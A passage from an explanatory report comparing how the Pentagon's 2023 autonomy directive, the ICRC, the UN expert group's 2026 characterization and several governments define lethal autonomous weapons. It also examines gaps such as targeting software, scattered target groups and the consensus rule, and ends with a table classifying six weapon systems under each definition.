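- March 2019: a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", a statement quoted again four years later in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*.
- 2022: Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Allen wrote in the same year that no Pentagon organization "has even tried" to get through it.
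- January 2023: at the briefing for civil society groups, the unnamed official said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive.
- August 2023: an unnamed senior Pentagon expert told DefenseScoop that the department had started the process under the new version, but that the subject was "not unclassified".
- September 2023: a spokesperson told the same outlet that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.
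- November 2023: a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*.
- March 2026: the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing, or had developed, lethal autonomous weapons.

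Breaking Defense took the 2019 statement to mean either that no weapon had met the conditions for review or that the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for those that did. Program offices may also have classified borderline weapons as semi-autonomous or defensive, and the spokesperson's statement would still have been true. The 2022 statements show that nobody had completed the review, but they do not rule out a waiver.

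The remark from August 2023 is the only public sign that a review has begun, and it is a weak one. The expert did not say whether a service had submitted a weapon or whether anyone had approved it. The publicly confirmed total is therefore zero reviews and zero waivers, but after 2022 that total is a poor guide to the actual number.

The Pentagon's change from answering to not answering is weak evidence that weapons have gone through review. Confirming that a weapon had been reviewed would tell an adversary more than saying that none had. But organizations that keep secrets often refuse to comment on everything so that a refusal reveals nothing, and the Pentagon gave DefenseScoop no explicit reason.

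Tan, in Just Security, thinks a natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. He adds that no report contradicts this, though the Pentagon has not confirmed it. The directive alone doesn't support his reading, because it allows such a weapon once the senior officials approve it. Tan also mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, as one of the projects that could eventually produce such a weapon.

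The defense policy act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to send the congressional defense committees a yearly list of the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, that have received waivers, that are under review or that failed review, with dates for the approvals and waivers. The first report was due by December 31, 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024), each report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

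An unclassified report is not necessarily published, and the Pentagon can put sensitive entries in the annex. As of early December 2026, neither the Pentagon nor the committees appear to have released the first report. Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, part of the next year's defense policy act, the committees must also receive the reason for each waiver the Deputy Secretary grants, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The expected duration is useful because the directive sets no time limit on waivers. No waiver notice appears to be public either, so some members of Congress may know how many reviews and waivers there have been, but the public does not.

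### Replicator

Replicator was the most prominent test of the Pentagon's openness. Hicks, who had approved the 2023 directive as Deputy Secretary, announced the program that August as a way to keep pace with China by fielding several thousand cheap, expendable drones within two years. The announcement raised the question of whether any of them would choose their own targets.

DefenseScoop reported that Hicks said Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and that the department had been using autonomous weapons for decades, for instance on Aegis destroyers. The "not synonymous" claim would be true whether none of the drones or half of them could select and engage targets alone.

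Fourteen civil society groups wrote to ask whether Replicator would involve autonomous lethal force. The Pentagon declined to reply, according to Public Citizen, one of the groups. Officials have mostly justified the secrecy by saying they don't want to tip off adversaries. That is a good reason not to disclose which drone has which mode, since an enemy could use the information to jam or fool it, but a weaker reason not to say whether the program contains any autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's own definition.

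Nobody has said publicly whether a Replicator drone went through senior review, received a waiver or qualified for an exemption. A program with two years to deliver had a strong incentive to buy drones that already counted as semi-autonomous, but that doesn't show that it did. Pressure to make such drones more autonomous was likely to grow. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, jamming and other countermeasures had made Ukraine's and Russia's drones less effective since late summer 2024, and China's defenses were expected to have a similar effect on American drones, making fully autonomous weapons more urgent. If a service responded by adding an autonomous mode to its existing drones, the 2023 directive would require a review, and the service would again be the first to decide whether that requirement applied.

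The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. An Autonomous Warfare Command is to follow, and Vincent (2026) described the steps toward setting it up in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

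The new manager and the new command could make it less clear who classifies a drone. The 2023 directive makes the military services, the Special Operations Command, and the Pentagon's agencies and field activities responsible for submitting weapons for review. It doesn't mention the manager or the command, neither of which existed when Hicks approved it. If either develops drones itself, and not under one of the listed bodies, the directive doesn't make clear who must submit them.

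### When the target group scatters

Even a program office that isn't trying to avoid review would have trouble interpreting the phrase "specific target group". In Tan's example, a brigade selects a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before its drone swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm is still semi-autonomous if it hunts the tanks one by one.

The argument for calling the swarm semi-autonomous is that someone at the brigade selected these tanks. The glossary doesn't say that the members of a group must stay together, and a tank that has driven into a wood is still one of the ten the brigade chose. The directive also allows for moving targets, since a homing missile remains semi-autonomous when its seeker finds a ship that has moved. On this view, the swarm does what the missile does, with more targets over a larger area.

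The argument against is that the drones probably can't tell these tanks from any others. Recognition software can identify a model of tank, but usually not which column it came from. Suppose the ten tanks hide in a wood where five more of the same model are already parked. If the drones attack whichever tanks they find first, on average one strike in three will hit a tank that nobody selected. The swarm is then searching an area for a type of target, which doesn't count as a specific target group under the glossary. The comparison with the missile also weakens, because procedures can do much less to keep other targets out of view when the drones are searching a whole wood.

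Tan thinks the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the original selection. He adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would be responsible if the swarm then attacked unlawfully.

The argument against calling the swarm semi-autonomous is stronger, unless the brigade has good reason to believe no other tanks are nearby. If there are none, the same swarm running the same software will hit only selected tanks, and calling it semi-autonomous does little harm. So the right classification depends on facts that only exist on the day of the attack, but the program office has to classify the weapon before development and again before fielding, possibly years earlier.

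The office can settle in advance what the drones do when a formation breaks up. A swarm that stops or prompts an operator for new instructions is fairly clearly semi-autonomous. A swarm that keeps hunting for targets has an autonomous mode, on the better reading, and should go to the senior officials.

If the program office has treated the swarm as semi-autonomous, a brigade officer who lets the drones continue might be taking them outside their exemption without realizing it. Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify the definition for such cases in the update that the President ordered in June. One sentence on whether a group still counts as a group after it is scattered would help.

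### Targeting software and other agencies

The directive doesn't apply to some systems at all, so the question of how a service intends to use them never arises. The most important of these is software that finds and recommends targets. The Pentagon's main example is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources to help staff identify targets. According to CSIS, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a formal program of record in March 2026, and effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces.

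Suppose software of this kind marks a truck as hostile and an officer clicks to approve a drone strike. The Pentagon would say that the officer selected the target, so neither the software nor the drone needs senior review, whether the officer spent ten minutes or two seconds on the evidence. The directive requires a weapon's controls to help operators make informed decisions, but this duty doesn't cover the software that made the recommendation. Tan points to the war in Iran as evidence that AI already advises on, or automates, steps before and after a weapon fires.

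Unarmed drones are outside the directive too. Human Rights Watch notes the criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first used them unarmed, for surveillance. Under the 2023 version, a service can still develop an unarmed aircraft that finds and follows people by itself, and no senior review is required. If the service later adds a missile, the directive applies and the service must then classify the drone.

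The directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes. If the Army and the CIA bought the same autonomous attack drone, only the Army would need the approval of three senior officials under the directive. The CIA may have its own rules for such a weapon, but they don't appear to be public. Human Rights Watch notes that in 2023 no government-wide policy covered autonomous weapons in policing or at the border.

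### Would it help to review the whole kill chain?

The kill chain is the military's name for the steps from detecting a target to striking it. In a CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose treating the AI software that runs this chain as a weapon system in its own right. Their definition would cover "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or is software that commands one. They argue that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that directs many drones, while people still apply the Pentagon's definition to the drone.

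The proposal does address a real weakness in the current definition. Suppose software picks a target and orders a drone to hit it, and nobody approves the strike. The drone on its own hardly looks autonomous, because it doesn't choose anything. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because the directive defines an operator as a person and no person selected the target. The definition covers this case only if someone treats the software and the drone as a single weapon system. That would be a fair reading, since the Pentagon already treats the radar, computer and gun of the Navy's missile-defense system as one weapon. But the program office would have to choose that reading, and the drone and the software might belong to different offices.

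| Case | 2023 directive | CSIS's proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a target, a person approves it, a drone strikes | Software outside the directive; drone semi-autonomous | Not covered, because a person still intervenes |
| Software chooses a target and sends a drone, with no approval | Unclear unless software and drone count as one system | Covered |
| Software could do this, but the unit requires a person to approve each strike | Exempt if the service intends no autonomous mode | Covered, though an exemption based on intention might still spare it |
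| Software sends ammunition or intelligence reports to units | Outside the directive | Not covered by the definition, but perhaps by the paper's explanation of it |

The last row of the table shows a problem with the proposal. Bondar and Mande say their change would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is far broader than their definition and could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. But their definition would leave out Maven as long as a person approves each strike, so it wouldn't address the case of the officer who approves a target in two seconds.

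It would also be hard to decide what a review had approved. Bondar and Mande want one layer of software that can direct any drone that any service buys, and every new drone or target type might be a substantial change that needs a new review. In 2022, Allen considered a similar problem, whether each retraining of a machine-learning model should send a weapon back to the senior officials. He argued that they could instead approve the process for producing training data and testing updates, and list in advance the new features that would require another review. Bondar and Mande's proposal would probably need a similar arrangement to work.

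Bondar and Mande want the United States to catch up with Russia and Ukraine on autonomous weapons, and they see a wider definition as a way to ensure accountability for software while the military fields it faster. Their definition would leave the Pentagon's procedure as it is, so the service that wants the software would still decide first whether it meets the definition. The definition also wouldn't apply to the CIA.

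## How do states at the United Nations define autonomous weapons?

At the United Nations, any one of 128 countries can block a proposed wording, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its definition of an autonomous weapon by itself. In September 2026, after more than ten years of meetings, delegates agreed on a common description, which they call a characterization rather than a definition and which is not binding. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by their operator. This resembles the Pentagon's definition but depends more on a weapon's capabilities and less on its owner's intentions.

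### How one country can block a word

The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its detailed rules are in protocols about particular kinds of weapon, such as mines and booby-traps, and each protocol binds only the countries that join it. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before anyone used them, and 111 countries belonged to it in May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

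The convention's members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and began with informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to any member, to discuss "lethal autonomous weapon systems", although nobody had agreed on what the term meant. Weapons treaties usually define their subject at the outset. Just Security's *What to watch for at this week's pivotal international meeting* explains that this is harder here because an autonomous weapon is a system with certain capabilities, not a specific object like a landmine.

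Both the expert group and the convention's conferences work by consensus, meaning they adopt a text only if no country objects. Any country can therefore block the whole text or any word in it. This favors countries that want no new rules, because the existing law continues if the talks fail. According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, one of the most prominent criticisms of the expert group is that consensus has allowed some participants to block progress.

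The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority. On October 29, 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. In Geneva, a single objection from the United States, Russia, Israel or Belarus could have stopped the same text. (North Korea has not joined the convention.)

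Supporters of consensus argue that rules without the main military powers would leave most of the relevant weapons unregulated. Some countries that want a treaty accept this argument. South Africa called for negotiations in September 2026 but warned against moving them out of the convention, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

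### What governments and the Red Cross proposed

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, supplied much of the vocabulary. In 2014 it introduced the term "critical functions". Modern weapons automate many tasks, such as navigation and flight control, that raise no legal or ethical concerns, so the ICRC proposed to look only at the functions that do. It first listed four, which were acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In 2015 it reduced them to two, selecting and attacking. "Selecting" now included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and "attacking" meant using force against it.

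The ICRC's current definition, from 2026, covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. It applies whether or not a weapon uses artificial intelligence, learns, is lethal or is being watched by a person, so it includes many defensive weapons already in service. This breadth fits the ICRC's policy, which is to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and to restrict the others. A government can accept a broad definition more easily if most of the weapons it covers remain legal.

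The American definition, in the Pentagon directive, is similar. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article on the website of the US Air Force's Air University, calls the directive's 2012 version the most common definition. In a working paper for the expert group in September 2025, the United States described an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can begin and carry out every action needed to engage a target. It wanted to exclude a missile that locks on after launch if the operator expects it to find the intended target. This exclusion suits a country that relies on homing missiles, but it also rests on the argument that a person has already chosen the target.

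In 2011, a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned aircraft defined autonomy much more narrowly. It counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher level intent and direction", which roughly means grasping what its commander wants and working out how to achieve it. No weapon came close, so by this definition Britain had no autonomous weapons and no prospect of any. In April 2018, British delegates told the expert group that the Phalanx, a ship's gun that the Pentagon counts as autonomous, could detect a target from parameters set by its controller but could not detect and select one by its own reasoning. That month, a House of Lords committee complained that the British definition was out of step with those of other governments. By 2023 the ministry had no official definition, and it declined another Lords committee's recommendation to adopt one.

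China's 2018 position paper listed five features, and a weapon had to have all of them:

- it carries enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes or has control during the whole task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills or maims regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and can develop beyond what people expect.

Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, and the law of war already forbids weapons that kill indiscriminately. A ban on weapons with all five features would therefore affect hardly any weapon that a country might build. China announced its support for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons that same month. In 2022 it proposed distinguishing "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have much the same five features, from "acceptable" ones, which stay under human control.

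Russia's 2019 working paper defined an autonomous weapon as an unmanned technical means, "other than ordnance", that carries out combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator. The definition is broad in that it includes support missions, which need not involve force. But a drone that destroys itself by hitting its target is arguably ordnance, so the definition could leave out one of the most common types of weapon in the war in Ukraine.

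France also began with a narrow definition. In 2016 it defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as having no human supervision at all and no link to the chain of command, and said that no such system existed. By July 2022 it had joined Germany and several other European countries in proposing that countries ban systems that operate completely outside human command and regulate those with some autonomy in their critical functions. In September 2025, when the expert group was arguing over its own description, France wanted that description to "remain wide reaching".

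The narrow definitions allow a government to condemn autonomous weapons without giving up any that it owns. That may not have been the aim, since a diplomat in 2011 or 2016 could reasonably have thought that the real problem lay in future machines. The American and ICRC definitions also leave target selection unexplained. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which compares the main definitions, the law professor Aurel Sari notes that most of them depend on target selection, but that there is no authoritative account of what it involves.

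Sari gives the example of an operator who tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain kind. The operator chooses the category, and the weapon finds a particular vehicle in that category. If "selection" means the whole process, the weapon has not selected the target alone. If it means only the last step, the weapon has selected the target alone, but the definition leaves out the operator's part. Much of the expert group's drafting concerned this problem.

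### The rolling text, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 the convention's members asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so countries that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same draft. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the draft in 2024 and kept revising it in response to comments, so delegates called it the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six full or partial versions from late November 2024 to early September 2025 alone.

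The opening description changed more than its length would suggest:

| Version | The weapon and its components | What it can do | Who does not intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | "Integrated combination" | Select and engage | "A human user" |
| December 2025 | "Functionally integrated combination" | Identify, select and engage | "A human operator" |
| June 2026 | Weapons and "functionally integrated" components | Identify, select and engage | "A human operating the system" |
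| September 2026 (adopted) | Components "operating together" | Identify, select and engage, with loss of life | "A human being operating the system" |

#### Whether to keep "lethal"

Countries had argued about the word "lethal" for a decade. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep it because it is in the group's mandate, according to Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025), a report for the disarmament program Reaching Critical Will. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and others considered it unnecessary. They argued that the law of war does not distinguish between weapons by lethality, that death is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects.

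In den Bosch kept the word "lethal" but tried to limit its effect. The May 2025 version defined it as the capacity to cause death to a person, and added that a system still fit the description even if a particular use of it killed nobody. In September 2025 he removed the definition as unnecessary but kept the addition.

Laura Varella, who wrote the report, said some of the word's defenders might have legitimate technical reasons, but wondered whether others wanted to prolong the debate indefinitely or get a text that covered only a few weapons. She noted that they were the most heavily militarized countries and their allies. Her organization campaigns for a ban, and she offered no direct evidence of their motives. The compromise weakens the suspicion somewhat, because countries that wanted only a few weapons covered accepted that a weapon's capacity to kill was enough, whatever its use.

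Austria warned the same meeting that adopting a "low-quality definition" for the sake of consensus could damage the discussion "for decades or even centuries". The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

#### Whether to add "identify"

In 2019, the group's first agreed conclusion on the subject referred to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target". Because of the "or", autonomy in any one of these functions would be enough. The November 2024 draft used "identify and/or select, and engage", and the May 2025 draft dropped "identify". Several delegations were content with that change, but a few insisted on restoring the word.

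Some delegates used "identify a target" to mean developing a target profile, the set of features that marks something as a target, while others used it to mean recognizing an object on the battlefield that fits the profile. If engineers program a drone with the shape and heat signature of an enemy armored vehicle, and the drone then finds one and attacks it, the drone has identified a target only in the second sense, because people wrote the profile.

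With "and" between the three functions, a weapon has to perform all of them to meet the definition. If "identify" had the first meaning, the weapon would have to set its own target profiles. The ICRC warned that this would exclude many autonomous weapons, which cannot do so. It proposed restoring "identify" with a sentence explaining it, and the chair offered that as a compromise on the last day of the September 2025 session.

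Sari thinks that the way a person and a weapon divide the work matters more than the words joining the functions. In his view, no weapon in service does all the work of identification or selection alone, and none will soon, because it would need the computing power and intelligence of a headquarters. This is a good argument against relying on a list of verbs. The group kept the list, but it also began to describe the division of work in a separate subparagraph.

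#### The December 2025 wording

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, characterized a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The combination had to be able to "identify, select, and engage a target", and to do this "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". Three subparagraphs qualified the description:

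- A weapon did not fall outside it merely because a human operator had set the parameters of the targets.
- A weapon did not fall outside it merely because someone could use it without loss of life, for instance to destroy objects or to injure.
- Countries could later change the description or exclude certain types of system.

Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that in den Bosch explained several changes to observers in January 2026, including the change from "user" to "operator". A "user" could be the general who orders an attack, as well as the soldier at the controls. If the general counts, a government could argue that a human user has intervened in almost every attack. "Operator" is narrower, so it leaves less room for that argument. The later versions refer to a person "operating the system", which describes what the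 person does rather than their job title.

Some of the observers still doubted that the subparagraph on parameters solved the problem with "identify". The subparagraph created another problem, because a missile that an operator sends at one particular ship might count as autonomous, since the operator has set the parameters of the target.

On March 5, 2026, the chair added a sentence excluding a system from the definition when a person chooses the specific target. By June the exclusion applied when "the personnel planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack" determined the specific target or group of targets. The choice can therefore be made by planners who do not operate the weapon. Sari considers the exclusion sound, because a weapon that attacks a target someone has already chosen has no alternatives to choose from. He also excludes mines, because a mine reacts to whatever sets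 it off without comparing anything.

### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

The description was still changing during the last week of the group's mandate. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the chair's new suggestions on this paragraph, dated August 31, and a revised draft report, dated September 3. The group adopted its final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on September 4.

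Paragraph 25, which EJIL: Talk! quotes, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and "technological components operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", in a way that kills people, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Subparagraphs A to C again cover target parameters, effects and future changes.

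#### A class of targets and a chosen target

Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch put several "understandings" on record. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, which is not an official record, he explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The characterization does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and the group had considered and rejected proposals to make it do so.

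He also explained the two sentences of subparagraph A. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they identified, and a weapon sent against it falls outside the characterization. A weapon sent against a category or class of targets is covered by the characterization, because the system itself determines which members of the class to attack.

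The Pentagon drew nearly the same line in 2023, between a particular formation of tanks and all tanks of one model. The chair's distinction probably leaves the same difficulty, since the chair's explanation doesn't settle what happens if the formation scatters before the weapon arrives.

A larger difference between the two definitions is that the Pentagon's line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the service intends, while a weapon that can find and attack targets on its own meets the main description in paragraph 25 even if its owner never plans to use it that way. Whether subparagraph A then excludes the weapon seems to depend on the attack. The same drone would fall outside the characterization if its crew sent it to destroy one truck they had picked out, but inside it if they sent it to look for any truck of that type.

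The exclusion may be narrower than it appeared in the June draft. As 日本時事新聞 paraphrases it, a weapon is excluded when the people who plan or carry out the attack determine both the specific target and the timing. If so, a drone that waits for hours until a chosen vehicle appears might still fall under the characterization, because nobody set the time of the attack.

#### Weapons in networks

The words "operating together" are also new. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which Sari writes in EJIL: Talk! would have covered only components that a weapon cannot work without. On that reading, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have been excluded, because the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegates that the new phrase had the same meaning but avoided terms they interpreted in different ways.

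Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination of machines makes up the autonomous weapon system. In a network, one sensor may find a possible target, a computer may confirm it and a weapon elsewhere may attack it, and each of these roles can pass to another machine as circumstances change. This is a serious problem for a lawyer who has to review a weapon before its purchase. But the older wording also had a weakness, because a government could have argued that it had split the functions among separate devices and that none of them was an autonomous weapon.

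The adopted wording still does not cover software that only advises a person, as long as that person chooses the target. SIPRI noted that an earlier draft would not cover AI decision-support systems, such as those Israel has reportedly used to inform targeting in Gaza.

#### Turkey's reservation

Before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record the conditions on which it would join the consensus. It understood paragraph 25 to be descriptive and not to prejudge future understandings. It also understood that the elements as a whole created no new legal obligations, and maintained that the group's work should not be a step toward a legally binding instrument.

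Turkey accepted the word "must", which appears in several paragraphs, only as a reference to obligations that each country already has. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, whose members must review new weapons, and it did not want a paragraph on legal reviews to imply that it was bound by the same rule. It added that references to "control" and "human judgment" should not mean constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use.

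The other countries did not have to accept these readings. But Turkey could have blocked the report, and its statement shows what it thought it was agreeing to. The countries agreed on the wording, but a country could accept it while rejecting the conclusions others wanted to draw from it.

Other delegations were more positive about the description than about the rest of the report. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the United States said that a characterization had "long eluded" the group, partly because it should be neither too broad nor too narrow. Italy considered the description broad enough to refine in later negotiations. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes to the text and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice.

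The ICRC's main objection was to the rules for the weapons described. The December draft had prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC noted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text. It said the group could not agree on new prohibitions or restrictions and mostly confirmed general principles.

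### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 and endorsed the elements, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Negotiators spent hours on a few words, and the talks ended after four in the morning on November 21, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

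The conference gave the expert group a two-year mandate to draw up an instrument by consensus, again without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The mandate does not include the word "negotiate". The text is to set out how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how countries should implement it. The group will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the convention's members should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will report to the members' annual meeting in 2028.

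That is a step beyond the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements. The outcome combines parts of several proposals that 日本時事新聞 compared:

| Proposal or decision | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other countries | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
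| Another proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

The United States argued in a working paper that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and it saw no proof that autonomous weapons need new legal limits. It also argued that a non-binding text would be easier to revise as technology and military practice change, and that countries could apply it without waiting for ratification. This flexibility is an advantage when the subject is changing so fast, but it also means that a government can depart from the text without breaking the law.

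Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Russia considered the existing law of war sufficient and raised procedural objections. The objections forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and it never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. In September Russia had said that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that each country should decide for itself how humans control such weapons.

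Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. They wanted negotiators, not another discussion group, to settle the remaining disagreements. Support for using the rolling text as a basis for negotiations had grown from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members of the convention among these supporters and, during the conference, 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

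These numbers could not overcome the consensus rule, and they will not in 2028 either. The group has to adopt its recommendation on legal form by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a protocol, and any country that wants a treaty can block a recommendation against one. A diplomat from a country that supports new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

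Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that countries should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Countries that had failed to get a full ban on antipersonnel mines within the convention signed a separate treaty in 1997, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a stricter definition, but the countries most likely to build the weapons might not accept it.

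### What the characterization obliges anyone to do

Paragraph 25 does not itself require any country to count its autonomous weapons, declare them or stop building them. Panama, which wants a treaty, and Turkey, which does not, both said that the elements are not binding. Even if the elements became binding, the characterization in paragraph 25 would not make any weapon illegal, because it only determines which weapons the other elements apply to.

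Under those elements, countries should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and be able to stop them where feasible. Countries should also guard against biased data and people relying too much on the machine. Some of these points restate duties under the law of war, which binds countries whatever they call a weapon. The elements do not make the other points legally binding.

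The characterization does not change the U.S. directive, which still determines which weapons the three senior officials review. It also does not govern the yearly reports that Congress requires on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", although they use the same term. The Pentagon could use the wording in an updated directive, but nothing the delegates agreed in Geneva requires it to.

The characterization will probably matter mainly as a starting point for the next text. The conference's endorsement makes it harder for a government to go back to a definition like China's from 2018 or Britain's from 2011, though subparagraph C leaves every part of the characterization open to change. If the members adopt a protocol, it may define the weapons differently, and it will bind only the countries that join. India has proposed that governments also use the meetings to discuss how they apply the elements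 at home, and the United States has suggested voluntary exchanges about national practice. The expert group next meets from March 1 to 5, 2027.

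## Would the same weapon count under each definition?

If a US military service wanted to buy six well-known systems today, it would probably need senior review for only one, an Israeli drone that finds and attacks radars. The Red Cross (ICRC) definition covers three of the six and arguably a fourth. The characterization that the UN expert group adopted in September 2026 clearly covers two, and China's 2018 list covers none.

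The six systems work like this:

- **Phalanx.** This is the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, the missile-defense gun that can fire automatically while a sailor watches.
- **Harpy.** This Israeli drone carries a warhead and is a loitering munition, meaning that it circles over an area until it finds something to attack. When it detects a radar's signals, it dives on the radar.
- **LRASM.** Lockheed Martin builds the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile for the US Air Force and Navy. An aircraft crew launches it toward an enemy ship or group of ships far over the horizon, and the missile's own sensors find the ship.
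- **A small drone with terminal guidance.** A pilot flies the drone by video and picks a target, and software then steers the final dive. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked this way and could keep chasing the chosen target after losing the data link, according to Just Security.
- **Targeting software.** Programs such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System recommend targets to commanders, who decide what to do with the recommendations.
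- **A landmine.** A simple mine explodes when something presses on it.

In the table, an asterisk marks an inference from the wording of a definition or rule. The other entries come directly from the wording or from a classification published by an official body or outside expert.

| System | Pentagon, 2023 | ICRC, 2026 | UN expert group, 2026 | China, 2018 | Senior review under the 2023 directive? |
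|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Autonomous: fires without approval for each shot | Covered: the ICRC names close-in weapons | Covered: can find and attack crewed aircraft alone* | Not covered: a sailor can stop it* | No: exempt as supervised defense of a crewed ship* |
| Harpy | Arguably autonomous: seeks a type of target | Covered: finds radars by their signals* | Covered: chooses within a class of targets* | Not covered: attacks only radars and does not learn* | Yes: attacks with explosives and defends nothing* |
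| LRASM | Semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's view: the crew selects the ship or group | Arguable: the crew may not know which ship it will hit* | Depends on the attack: not covered if people chose the ship or formation* | Not covered: attacks only ships and does not learn* | No, if the Pentagon's view is right* |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous: the pilot selects the target | Not covered: only locks on to a chosen target | Not covered: a person chose the specific target* | Not covered: a pilot controls most of the flight* | No: exempt as semi-autonomous* |
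| Targeting software | Not a weapon system | Not covered: only helps people decide | Not covered: a person still chooses the target* | Not covered: carries nothing that kills* | No: outside the directive |
| Landmine | Excluded by name | Covered: a sensor or trigger sets it off | Unclear: Sari would exclude mines | Not covered: cannot learn* | No: outside the directive |

### Phalanx: autonomous but exempt

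The Phalanx is autonomous under the Department of Defense glossary even though a sailor can override it. It doesn't need senior review because supervised weapons that defend crewed ships are exempt. If the Navy removed the supervisor, the gun would still count as autonomous but would lose the exemption.

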